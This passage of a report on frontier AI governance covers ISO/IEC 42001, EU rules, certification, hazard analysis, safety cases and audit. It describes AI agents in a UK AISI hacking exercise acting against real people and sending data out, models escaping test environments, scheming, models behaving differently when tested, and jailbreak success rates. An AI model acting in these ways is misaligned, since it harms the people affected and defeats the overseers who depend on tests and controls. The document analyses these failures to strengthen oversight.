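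Clause 6 requires a risk assessment and a process for impact assessments. The risk assessment covers whatever could stop the organisation from meeting its AI objectives, while the impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. For example, if thieves stole a model with strong hacking capabilities, the developer might lose some sales, but the thieves might use the model to disable hospital computer systems. A developer that did only the risk assessment could rate the theft as a moderate commercial risk.

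After assessing its risks, the organisation chooses controls and compares them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A. The annex groups these under nine objectives: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. As Mohandas explains, an organisation need not adopt all 38, but it must justify each inclusion or exclusion in a statement of applicability. For example, a company that trains its own models from scratch might exclude a control on suppliers' models, and an auditor could check that justification by looking for suppliers' models on its servers. Another annex gives guidance on implementing the controls, which Splunk notes an organisation may adopt, modify or ignore.

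None of the 38 controls sets a capability level at which a developer must hold back a model. The standard requires an organisation to have risk criteria but lets it decide what they are, much as California's SB 53 lets developers choose the standards in their own safety frameworks. Two developers could both be certified even if one tolerated a hundred times as much risk as the other. A certifier could object if a developer broke its own criteria, had none, or had criteria plainly unsuited to its business.

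Internal audit and management review make up most of the checking. Internal auditors test whether the system meets both the standard and the organisation's own rules. Top management reviews their findings, incidents and changes in circumstances, and decides what to alter. The standard lets the organisation choose the interval, and many companies hold one review a year, which suits a factory better than a developer whose models change every few months.

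### Corrective action at the UK AI Security Institute

Under Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation responds to a failure by containing it, finding its causes, looking for similar failures elsewhere, making changes, and later checking whether the changes worked. UK AISI followed nearly the same sequence after the hacking exercise of July 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* (2026) does not mention the standard, but describes each step in unusual detail.

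On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within minutes, staff were investigating what the agent had done. They declared an incident, halted the related evaluations and cut off colleagues' access to the strongest models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then searched all 122 runs of the exercise for similar behaviour, using automated scans and expert reading, and found it in ten. The institute also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

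The report names several causes besides the models. Staff had left internet access open, and some task instructions were wrong. General security monitoring raised the alarm, but it caught the traffic only after the fact. The institute had also judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Management reviews are meant to catch outdated decisions like this one, but an annual review could easily have missed it.

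In August the institute promised three changes. It would turn internet access off by default and require staff to justify granting it. It would monitor evaluations as they ran and be able to block actions outside the task. It would also reconsider how it designs evaluations, assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and add extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. The institute also promised to audit past evaluations for behaviour it had missed, and said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, whose scope the two were still settling.

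On 1 October UK AISI reported that it had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. It called this the first phase of the work and listed what remained. Later that month it published a separate inquiry into why the models had behaved as they did.

This is a good record by the standards of the field. The institute named its own errors within days, kept the riskiest work on hold until it had made the changes, and published the result. But clause 10 also requires evidence that a correction works, and announcing a new monitor does not provide it. An auditor would want to see the monitor block a harmless but forbidden connection on a day the evaluation team did not choose. The auditor would also look for an owner, a deadline and a written result for the audit of past evaluations, because a promise to search old records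 is easy to postpone once normal work resumes.

### Guidance, legal duties and product standards

Companies often cite ISO/IEC 42001 together with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but NIST offers no certification against its framework. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary guidance, and it describes desirable outcomes instead of requirements that an organisation either meets or fails. A company can honestly say that it uses the framework after adopting a small part of it. The framework's contents also depend on current politics. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

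Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to run a documented quality management system. The article lists 13 elements, including design control, testing before and after development, data management, incident reporting and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The requirement was due to apply in August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act. The deadline for other high-risk systems is August 2028.

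EN 18286, the European standard for meeting Article 17 (prEN 18286 in draft), is now final. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. Authorities presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard complies with the legal duties it covers, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't bring that presumption. Another difference, according to the law firm CMS in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, is that "quality" in the European draft meant legal compliance and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, not customer satisfaction.

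The European Commission requested the standard in May 2023, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, so it took more than three years to arrive. Anthropic issued all nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in that time. A slow process would be a serious problem for a standard that listed dangerous capabilities, but it is tolerable for a management standard, which describes how to run a cycle of decisions and can stay useful while the models change.

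Article 17 covers high-risk systems, so it does not directly apply to a company that only trains a general-purpose model. For the most capable of these models, the EU relies on its Code of Practice. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, analyses the part of the code closest to a management system. Providers must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report concentrates on how to divide the four responsibilities, which it found most in need of clarification.

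A product safety standard applies to the product itself. A standard for electric kettles might limit how hot the handle can get, and a laboratory can boil a kettle and measure it. A manufacturer with an excellent management system can still design a kettle that burns people, though it should find out sooner and fix the design. Frontier models have no equivalent test with an agreed pass mark, for the same reasons that their safety tests are hard to interpret. People therefore rely on management-system certificates for some of the reassurance that product tests provide elsewhere, and the certificates are poorly suited to that purpose.

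### What an accredited certificate attests

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A certification body audits the organisation, usually in two stages. Its auditors first read the documents to check whether the system is ready, then interview staff and sample records to check whether it operates. The certificate lasts three years, with annual audits in between, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*. If the certificate is accredited, an accreditation body such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States has assessed the certifier's competence and impartiality.

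An accredited certificate is a statement that a competent outside auditor sampled the management system and found that it met the standard within a declared scope. Auditors can issue one despite minor failures if the organisation has an acceptable plan to correct them. The certificate does not establish that the organisation's risk tolerance is sensible, that its models are safe, or that the records the auditors did not sample are accurate.

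Rules specific to certifiers of AI management systems came later, in July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the use of outside experts, the wording of certificates, and when to suspend a certificate or reduce its scope. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors needed specific competence criteria because the certification market was new. Accreditation bodies can use the document to assess certifiers.

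ISO/IEC (2025) gives the most space to audit time, with 14 of its 31 pages devoted to rules and worked examples for calculating how long an audit must take. The organisation being audited chooses the certifier and pays for each day, so without a minimum, certifiers could compete by promising to examine less.

Several frontier developers obtained certificates before these rules existed. Amazon announced one in November 2024, Anthropic in January 2025, and Microsoft, for its 365 Copilot products, in March 2025. Amazon's covered four cloud services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Bedrock gives customers access to models from Amazon and other companies, including Anthropic. A certificate for Bedrock is evidence about how Amazon runs that service, but not about how Anthropic trained Claude or how Amazon's researchers use unreleased models. Microsoft's certificate has the same limit,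 because 365 Copilot was built on models that OpenAI trained.

Anthropic is a more interesting case because it trains the models it sells. In its announcement, the company referred to policies for ensuring that AI systems are "designed, developed, and deployed responsibly". "Developed" could include training, but it is unclear from the announcement whether that meant every large training run, the research clusters, or unreleased models that only staff use. The worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests, before any public release, so an outsider would most want a certificate to cover those activities.

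Developers could easily remove doubt about what their certification covers by publishing the scope statement and the statement of applicability, redacted where necessary. A useful scope statement might read: "Training, evaluation, internal use and release of all models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on all owned and rented computers." Anyone who sees only a certification logo should assume a narrower scope, because that makes the audit cheaper and easier to pass.

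### Evidence on outcomes

No published study has yet tested whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer. Older management-system standards have been in use long enough for researchers to compare certified organisations with uncertified ones.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel matched Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, with similar companies that did not, for a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average earnings also grew faster. Injury rates fell only slightly, and total injury costs did not fall. Matching can't rule out that well-run companies, or companies expecting to grow, were more likely to seek certification.

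A standard aimed at safety seems to improve safety more than one with a different aim. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel examined OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard, in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024). Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, and the estimated effect of certification was a further reduction of about 20 per cent in their injury and illness cases.

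The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is mixed. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed about 3,700 American facilities in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. They suggested that the certificate's good reputation gave facilities a reason to take costly steps they would not have taken alone. Olivier Boiral studied nine certified organisations for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and found that adoption was largely ceremonial. The organisations kept up the documents and rituals the standard called for, but daily work changed much less, a separation researchers call decoupling.

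These findings are compatible, because thousands of sites can improve on average even if many of them change little, and Boiral's nine organisations are too few to show how common the problem is. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), by Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor, helps explain the variation. Their survey of certified firms in China found that firms put the quality standard into practice more thoroughly when their customers cared about it, monitored them and could punish them. Frontier developers' customers can monitor whether a service is reliable, but they can see almost nothing of training or internal research, where the danger may be greatest, so they put the least pressure on developers over those activities.

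Another reason not to apply the 20 per cent figure to catastrophic AI risks is that catastrophes are much rarer than injuries. Suppose that each frontier developer had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe without certification, and that certification halved it. Over five years, the chance that 20 developers would cause no catastrophe would be 37 per cent without certification and 61 per cent with it. A clean record would be unsurprising in either case, so it would not show whether certification had helped. Researchers could learn more from frequent, smaller failures, such as models running without approval or alerts that nobody answered, provided that developers counted and disclosed them.

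### PIP's certified quality system

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide. To sell them in the EU, PIP needed an approved body to examine its design file and certify its quality system, and it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. The approved design specified medical-grade silicone gel. For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unauthorised industrial silicone while keeping its quality-system certificate.

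French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV's auditors. In 2013 a French court convicted him of aggravated fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison.

According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. Comparing the amount of approved gel PIP had bought with the number of implants it had sold would probably have exposed the fraud quickly.

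TÜV argued that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it too. The court partly agreed, finding that European law at the time did not generally oblige certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal nevertheless found TÜV negligent.

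The poor execution explains why the fraud lasted so long, but relying on an audit of the management system alone was also a flawed idea. Even a diligent auditor works mostly from records that the organisation supplies, and PIP's staff prepared those records to mislead. The EU's reforms after the scandal acknowledged this weakness. They kept certification, but certifiers of medical devices must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and must normally test samples of the product during these visits.

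A frontier developer's certifier could adopt both checks that would have caught PIP. Testing the gel corresponds to recomputing a running model's hash and comparing it with the hash of the version that passed the tests. Checking the purchase records corresponds to accounting for computing power. If a developer paid for 100 million processor-hours in a quarter and its register of approved work accounts for 88 million, the auditor should ask about the other 12 million. Crashed jobs and idle machines may explain most of the gap, but so might an unregistered training run. The certifier would have to visit far more often than once in five years, since a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

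Both checks would catch a developer that ran something other than what it had declared, but not a declared model that was dangerous and had passed a weak test. PIP's inspectors could compare the gel with a specification for medical-grade silicone, but nobody has written an equivalent specification for a frontier model.

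## Hazard analysis and safety cases

No specification exists for a safe frontier model, so a developer has to work out for itself what a safe release requires. In other industries, safety engineers do this through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system and its operators could cause harm. They begin with the harm, trace it back to possible causes, and write a requirement to deal with each cause. They can then explain in a safety case why a system that meets those requirements is acceptably safe.

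### Methods that look for failures

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works down to its causes, joining them with "and" or "or". For example, criminals could misuse a dangerous model after its release if the tests miss the danger and the filter on users' requests also fails, or if somebody bypasses the release gate. Suppose that, for each release, the tests have a 5 per cent chance of missing the danger, the filter has a 2 per cent chance of failing, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody bypasses the gate (all invented figures). If the first two failures are independent, both happen in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of releases. Adding 0.001 for the bypass gives 0.002, or one release in 500. Halving the tests' miss rate would reduce the total by a quarter, but closing the bypass would halve it, so the company should probably fix the bypass first, even though it is the rarest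 of the three problems.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a bottom-up method in which the analyst lists every part of a system, every way each part can fail, and the effects of each failure. For example, if the register behind the release gate goes offline, no model can load, which is expensive but safe.

Both methods look for failures, but accidents can also happen when every component works as designed. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. To prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the aircraft's software locked it until each main landing gear strut carried 6.3 tons. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels skimmed over the water. According to Thomas (2018), reverse thrust was unavailable for nine seconds, and by then the aircraft had used 1,525 metres of the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The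 software had worked as its designers intended, and Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a similar case. A presentation from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, explains that the lander's leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. The software mistook these for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Such signals were normal for the sensors, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements.

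### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to identify potential causes of accidents in advance. As Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*, the method covers both broken parts and unsafe interactions between working parts.

STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a committee or a program, sends commands to the process below it and receives feedback. Its commands depend on its process model, which is its current representation of that process. In Warsaw, the software's process model was wrong because it still showed the aircraft as flying.

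Thomas (2020) sets out four steps for hazard analysis. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who can give which orders and what feedback they get. Next, they ask of each order when it would be unsafe to withhold it, give it, mistime it, or stop it too soon. Finally, they look for scenarios in which a reasonable controller would act in each of these unsafe ways.

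### A short STPA of a release decision

The method can analyse decisions as well as machines. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* analyses the approval and withdrawal of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker took off the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The hypothetical company with the release gate can analyse its own approvals in the same way.

It names two losses: people killed or injured in an attack that the model made easier, and people harmed because they lost a model they relied on. The main hazard for the first is a model in use whose safeguards are too weak for its capabilities. The main hazard for the second is the sudden absence of a model that does safety-critical work.

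| Controller | What it can order | Information it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Sets the risk tolerance, appoints the chief executive | Quarterly reports |
| Chief executive | Sets launch dates and budgets | Revenue, rivals' releases, advice from the head of safety |
| Head of safety | Approves a model, refuses it or withdraws approval | Test results, alerts, outside testers' reports |
| Release gate | Releases or withholds the decryption key | Signed records in the register |

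The next table takes one order, the head of safety's approval, through the four questions.

| Unsafe action | Example | Possible cause | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval not given | A repaired filter would stop a serious jailbreak, but the old one stays in use | Only the head of safety can sign, and is on a long flight | A deputy must decide on any repair to a safeguard within four hours |
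| Approval wrongly given | A model goes out with safeguards too weak for its capabilities | The launch team summarised the tests and left out three inconclusive runs | Testers must send all results directly to the head of safety |
| Approval given too early | Outside testers report a universal jailbreak the day after approval | The company had already announced the launch date | Nobody may announce a date before the last required report arrives |
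| Approval withdrawn too soon | Hospitals lose a model while using it to repair a flaw that attackers are exploiting | The head of safety did not know who depended on the model | The company must keep a list of critical users and be able to restrict a model to them |

The gate works correctly in all four examples, so an FMEA of the gate would miss them all. A careful analyst could include the announced launch date in a fault tree, but would have to think of it first, and STPA's questions about timing make that more likely. The resulting requirement applies to the marketing department, which few people would consider part of a safety system.

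Requirements can also conflict. A deputy who must decide within four hours is more likely to approve a bad repair. STPA exposes this conflict, but the company still has to resolve it, perhaps by letting the deputy approve only changes to the filter.

Keeping approval too long is probably a greater danger with frontier models than withdrawing it too soon. If someone publishes a new jailbreak a month after release, the head of safety has to hear about it, have the authority to withdraw the model, and be willing to do so even though the product is already earning money.

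### What these methods have found at AI developers

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct a generic frontier developer that uses an AI coding agent internally, and compared the orders each controller could give. One named controller could expand a model's deployment, but they found none who could reduce it. Four other responsibilities, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting the agent, had no named owner in the public record. One of the four, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising the assessments quarterly, corresponds to a duty under California's SB 53.

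These are gaps in what developers publish. As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, a company may well have given someone these powers without disclosing it. But outsiders can't tell whether it has, and the company could show them by publishing a job title.

Their STPA identified a scenario in which the person in charge correctly decides to stop the agent, but the order comes too late because the procedure for acting on the decision takes too long. They also used a third method, functional resonance analysis, to examine how a well-designed system could decay through ordinary work, even if nobody makes an error. The agent's code gradually fills the codebase, including the tests meant to catch its mistakes, and the agent then reads that code as context for its next task. Human reviewers see the agent's explanation alongside its code, so they tend to check whether the code does what the explanation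 describes, and may never ask whether it should.

It is unknown whether any of this happens at a real company, because public documents describe only how work is supposed to be done. Other analysts would have found different hazards, and this team used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. The team chose not to rank its findings because there is too little public data on how often things go wrong.

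In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. Improving on an unstructured analysis is a low standard, but many developers may not meet it. Mylius found that frontier companies did not describe any structured approach to hazards in detail, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave most of them scores near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A company that tests only for a fixed list of dangers, such as biological and cyber risks, will be slow to notice others.

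STPA takes effort to learn. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) used it with people examining public-sector algorithms, and had to narrow the exercise because the full method was too complex. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detailed an analysis becomes, the more likely people are to mistake passing it for being safe. An analysis covers only the system its authors drew. If the release analysis above left out the research cluster, for example, it could be thorough and still miss the copy of the model most likely to cause harm.

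### Safety cases and Piper Alpha

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has three elements. The claim is a statement that could be false, such as "this pump is adequately safe for routine use". The evidence is test results, records and analyses. The argument, which people often leave out, explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The main claim rests on a smaller claim for each hazard: the patient's blood sugar will not fall too low, it will not rise too high, and the pump will not cause an infection.

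British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Safety cases spread to the offshore industry after Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded on 6 July 1988. A maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift, not knowing this, started the pump when another one stopped. The explosions and fire killed 167 people.

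The industry had safety rules before the Piper Alpha disaster, but *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) points out that these were often prescriptive codes. An operator could comply with a code on valves and pumps without considering how a missing valve and a poor shift handover might combine. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators analyse their own hazards and show a regulator how they control them. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this a legal duty, and an operator could not run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its case. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer does not need a regulator to accept its framework before releasing a model.

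British operators must usually reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means they may stop when the cost of a further safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this rule could help developers facing a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe, whose severity seems infinite. It's hard to see how, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Read literally, the rule would forbid any release with such a risk, so society would still have to decide what chance of catastrophe it will accept.

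### A sketch of a case for a frontier model

The hypothetical company could base its main claim on its earlier tolerance of 0.0001 expected biological attacks a year: "For the next 90 days, offering customers this model with its filters on will add no more than 0.0001 expected attacks a year." Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People make at most 10 capable attempts a year | Judgements by weapons and intelligence experts | People who plan attacks hide them |
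| Without filters, the model adds at most 1 percentage point to an attempt's chance of success | Capability tests, and trials in which novices work with and without a model | The model may hide its abilities, or the trials may have used an older one |
| The filters stop 999 attempts in 1,000 | 3,000 complete attacks by skilled testers, none of them successful | Real attackers may be more skilled or persistent |
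| Attackers can use only the filtered version | Access records, security tests and the gate's log | Thieves could run a stolen copy without filters |

The argument connecting the claims is the earlier multiplication, which gives 0.0001. The second claim limits the model's capability, and the third relies on tested safeguards.

The weakest step in the argument is from "our testers failed" to "attackers will fail", and developers depend on it more as models improve. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. A developer that cannot rule out such help can no longer rely on limited capability alone. The report also found that sophisticated attackers who get ten tries can still bypass safeguards about half the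 time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. Those figures are for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in what a model reads. Filters built specifically for biological weapons are probably harder to beat, but the third claim allows only one success in 1,000 complete attempts.

Collecting the evidence would also be slow. If a skilled tester needs one day for each realistic attack, 3,000 attacks would take that tester more than 13 working years. Automated attackers are faster, but they may all miss the same weakness.

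Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, would object that almost all of this evidence comes from after the company built the model. Engineers base the case for an aircraft engine's safety on decisions made throughout its design, as well as on flight tests. The York researchers think writers on frontier AI have borrowed the term "safety case" but mostly use it for an argument made just before release. In their sketch, the controls for each hazard cover development, deployment and the period after release. Our company could follow them by removing weapons research from the training data. Its case would then depend less on the filters, and a stolen copy of the model would be less useful to the thieves.

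### An outside review of a real case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Its argument was that such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a basic understanding of the model's own circumstances. Tests suggested that the model lacked both abilities, though lacking either would be enough to rule out such harm.

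*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised the safety case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but could not tell what it covered. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not define severe harm, and DeepMind had published no hazard analysis with it.

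The reviewers then examined the argument and the evidence separately. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind also had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could.

The reviewers cited two accidents against DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Because both cases were accidents, they do not show that a schemer could get a harmful change past people looking for one. But the CrowdStrike case shows that a single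 change can do enormous damage if ordinary checks miss it, which weakens DeepMind's premise considerably.

It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had written it as research. If it was research, some of the criticism is harsh, and the reviewers partly acknowledge this by attributing the gaps to the state of the field. But a company that used such a case to make a decision would need to fix all the gaps.

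### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment with no fire suppression system. The aircraft had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

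The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and summed up its findings in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He recalled that the Royal Air Force's engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The manufacturers wrote it and left 40 per cent of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. The people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for 30 years.

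Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind their authors that they are managing risk. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In a statement, he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review* (2009). But Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

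Leveson is more critical of safety cases. In testimony on offshore drilling, published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she argued that confirmation bias leads people who must show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and overlook other evidence. She also found "surprisingly little evidence" that regulating through safety cases works. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses "safety case" only for arguments for why a system is safe, the kind most exposed to this bias.

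Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend the method, reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that avoiding this bias when writing a safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Haddon-Cave and Leveson disagree about what the Nimrod crash shows. He still calls safety cases invaluable and believes a competent one would have saved the aircraft, whereas she cites the crash as a reason to doubt the whole approach. One accident can't settle the question, which would take a comparison of similar operators with and without safety cases. Leveson is right that advocates have little evidence of that kind.

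The proposed remedies mostly require authors to look for reasons they might be wrong. Hawkins has them stop after each layer of claims and search for two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a successful attack on the filters. An undercutting challenge breaks the link between claim and evidence, for instance by showing that the testers used only English. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) call such doubts "defeaters" and want authors to record each one and how they resolved it. Barrett and colleagues went further and wrote three counter-cases, each a full argument that DeepMind's reasoning was inadequate.

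These remedies are sensible and need few resources, but Hawkins demonstrates the method on a simplified pump, which doesn't show that the method prevents accidents. The advice to write cases in-house suits frontier developers less well than it suited the air force. People who knew too little about how crews used the Nimrod wrote its safety case. A developer's safety staff know the model very well, but their employer wants to release it, so somebody outside the company should write the counter-case.

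### Does the analogy with older industries hold?

Feakins and colleagues note that the argument for AI safety cases relies on their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This precedent supports the argument only as far as AI resembles those industries, and the claim that it does depends on at least five premises.

Safety cases suit systems with bounded uses. A reactor produces heat at one site, and an airliner has limits on speed, height and weight. Cars fit less well, since almost anyone may drive one almost anywhere. A general-purpose model is far less bounded than any of them, so a claim that it is "safe" covers too much to support. A safety case can still work for a narrow use, such as a model without internet access summarising patients' notes in one hospital. Analysts can also apply STPA to the developer's decisions, because only a limited number of people at a company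 can approve a release, however many uses the model has.

**Known failure mechanisms.** Engineers can calculate when to replace a metal part because they know how metal fatigues, but a neural network has no comparable list of parts and failures. Feakins and colleagues expect formal mathematical verification to be difficult for networks this complex. Fault trees and FMEA remain useful for the ordinary equipment around a model, such as key stores, filters and servers. STPA does not need failure rates, but *Unsafe at any AUC* examines whether it has to change for systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written procedures. Carlucci and colleagues found that STPA needed little adaptation, while functional resonance analysis needed more because it assumes that technology behaves consistently. This evidence is early and comes from people using the methods, and nobody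 has yet checked their predictions against a developer's records.

An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, which gives reviewers time to examine its safety case. This did not protect the Nimrod, whose engineers based its case on the original design while the aircraft aged. Reviewers of frontier models have less time. The outside review of DeepMind's case appeared in April 2026, ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case also relied on the absence of abilities such as situational awareness, which developers work hard to improve. A frontier model's safety case therefore has to expire, as its test records do. It would be quicker to keep one case for the company's release process and revise only the part about the model, but reviewers would have to check that the old sections still applied.

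**Accident data.** Aviation learned from its crashes, of which Leveson counts 18 in 1955 alone. Carlucci and colleagues put the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control over AI at zero, so they could not calculate a probability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence on AI risks more generally as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Without accident data, the numbers in a fault tree are mostly guesses, though its structure can still show which safeguards depend on each other. Near misses are a better source. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors check whether a developer actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident, as safety-critical industries try to do. Frontier developers had many near misses in 2026, including models that escaped their test environments. The industry can learn from these only if companies report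 them, and the lessons will not prepare anyone for a first catastrophe of a completely different kind.

**A system that does not react to its assessor.** An engine normally performs the same whether or not it is being inspected. Cars again provide an exception. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesels with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could find it in the code. A model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet search its weights for the cause.

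This last failure damages a safety case most because it weakens the tests of both capability and behaviour. Functional resonance analysis also fails if an agent deliberately works around its controls. STPA still helps if the analysts treat the model as a controller that may give harmful orders and include its abilities in the worst case. The resulting requirements can then limit what the model can reach, and auditors can check those limits without relying on the model's behaviour.

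## Internal and external audit of AI developers

The people who write a safety case or run a release gate are badly placed to judge their own work. Most large companies therefore employ internal auditors, who take no part in the work they examine, and pay outside auditors to do a second review. Outsiders have tested frontier models for several years, but developers began only in late 2026 to give them desks and accounts and let them see how the company makes decisions.

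### Three lines and a board

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body, uses a "three lines model" to divide responsibility for risk among three groups. Staff in the first line do the work and run its controls. Specialists in the second line, such as a compliance team, set limits, monitor risks and challenge the first line. The third line, internal audit, examines the other two and reports to the board of directors.

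At the company with the release gate, the first line includes the engineers who load models and the head of safety when approving a model, because the approval is part of the control. A separate risk team would count the waivers and question weak test records. An internal auditor would then check whether the gate worked and whether the risk team had ever challenged an approval. A small company might be tempted to give the head of safety the risk team's job too, but that person would then be monitoring their own decisions.

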